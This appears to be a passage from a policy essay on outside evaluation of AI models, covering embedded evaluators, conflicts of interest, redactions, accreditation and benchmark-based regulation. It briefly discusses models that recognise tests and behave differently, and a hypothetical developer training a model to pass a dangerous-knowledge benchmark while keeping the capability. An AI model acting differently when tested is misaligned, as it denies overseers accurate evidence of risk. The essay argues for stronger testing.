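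Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them. An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and wants to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the proposal.

Evaluators need that access partly because testing only the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it, and that much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Apollo Research (2026) also argues that evaluators need "white-box" access to a model's internal workings, because the visible behaviour of a model that recognises tests may be misleading.

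Short testing periods limit what evaluators can do with their access. AISI needed five months to build its Zero Energy network, so evaluators with a 30-day window before release can only run tests they already have.

Financial ties can bias even a competent evaluator. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes that AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Scale AI would struggle to meet the ownership condition because Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) describe a wider conflict of interest, in which the companies that make and sell AI also help design its evaluations, which then serve as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

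Even when the fee is fixed, a developer who picks the evaluators can privately hire several and publish only the best report. If each of five evaluators independently has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model, there is a 67% chance that at least one will clear it. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, or the developer could announce every assessment before it starts.

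Evaluators also need to control what they publish. The letter asks for full editorial control and for openness about methods, findings and the nature of the access. It also recommends using several organisations and letting them report where they disagree, which makes it easier to notice what one evaluator has missed.

Government evaluators don't automatically meet these conditions. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had been asked to report informally to the White House. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Some argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre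 more money and influence. It could also make unwelcome findings harder to publish.

OpenAI's first agreements with embedded assessors fall in between. On November 16, it signed with four organisations, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers them credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

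### Security and confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Outsiders with the same permissions as employees could see unreleased models, training methods and weaknesses in the company's defences, and each extra account gives a thief another way in. Published details of a dangerous test could also help an attacker. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions in METR's report.

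Evaluators can reduce these risks by working on the company's own machines and delaying the publication of sensitive details. Redactions are a harder problem because a developer can give the same reason for hiding a trade secret as for hiding an embarrassing result. Disclosing that a redaction exists, as METR did, doesn't show readers whether it was necessary, but a second evaluator or a regulator could check by reading the full text.

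Test makers also have secrets. For example, Scale told FedScoop that it has withheld DualChem's data. If neither side trusts the other with its material, a third party can run the test, as NIST does in AITE.

### Whether to accredit evaluators

Under accreditation, an official body would check evaluators' competence and independence before anyone relied on their reports. This would help buyers such as the housing office, which can't easily tell a good testing firm from a bad one. It would also give lawmakers a clear group of evaluators to assign compulsory tests to.

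Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a similar arrangement, in which a standards body would test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who suggested a US-led body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

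The main argument against accreditation is that accreditors would have to decide which methods count as competent before the field has settled on any. They might approve evaluators who follow today's methods and exclude those developing better ones. Accreditation also costs money, which favours large firms over small research groups. The largest AI companies could also influence the rules for the evaluators who test them.

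Accrediting evaluators for particular tests would avoid some of this. Laboratories in other fields are already accredited this way under ISO/IEC 17025, so a laboratory may be accredited for one chemical analysis but not another. An AI evaluator could first qualify to run a fixed benchmark with a published protocol. Nobody could yet design a comparable test of an evaluator's ability to judge whether a model is safe.

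### Rules based on immature measurement

A bad test can do more harm once a law relies on it. Suppose a law lets developers release any model that scores below 20% on a benchmark of dangerous knowledge. A developer could train its model to refuse questions in that benchmark's style but still answer them in another form. Officials who see that the model passed might then take fewer precautions than they would have without a test.

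Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which is harder to avoid when models recognise evaluations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and developers rarely make safety claims precise enough to check.

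Manheim replies in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that ignoring evaluations is as much a mistake as trusting them. That is a good argument for running tests, but it doesn't settle which tests should have legal force. A more relevant reply is that requirements can improve measurement, because they create demand for better tests and produce results that outsiders can criticise.

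Car emissions testing provides evidence for both sides. Volkswagen installed software that detected laboratory tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. In 2014, researchers measured its cars on the road and found far higher emissions. The EU made on-road tests compulsory for new types of car in 2017. The legal limits gave Volkswagen a reason to cheat, but they also gave the researchers a standard for judging the road results. However, the correction took years, and AI models change much faster than cars.

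The objection is strongest against fixed pass marks. A duty to test, disclose the method and results, and admit outside evaluators creates less false assurance because it doesn't involve certifying anything as safe. It also produces evidence for improving the tests. Article 55 and the EU's Code mostly take this approach. Pass marks make more sense where people can check the answers and agree on what counts as a failure, as with the deadline for contesting an eviction.
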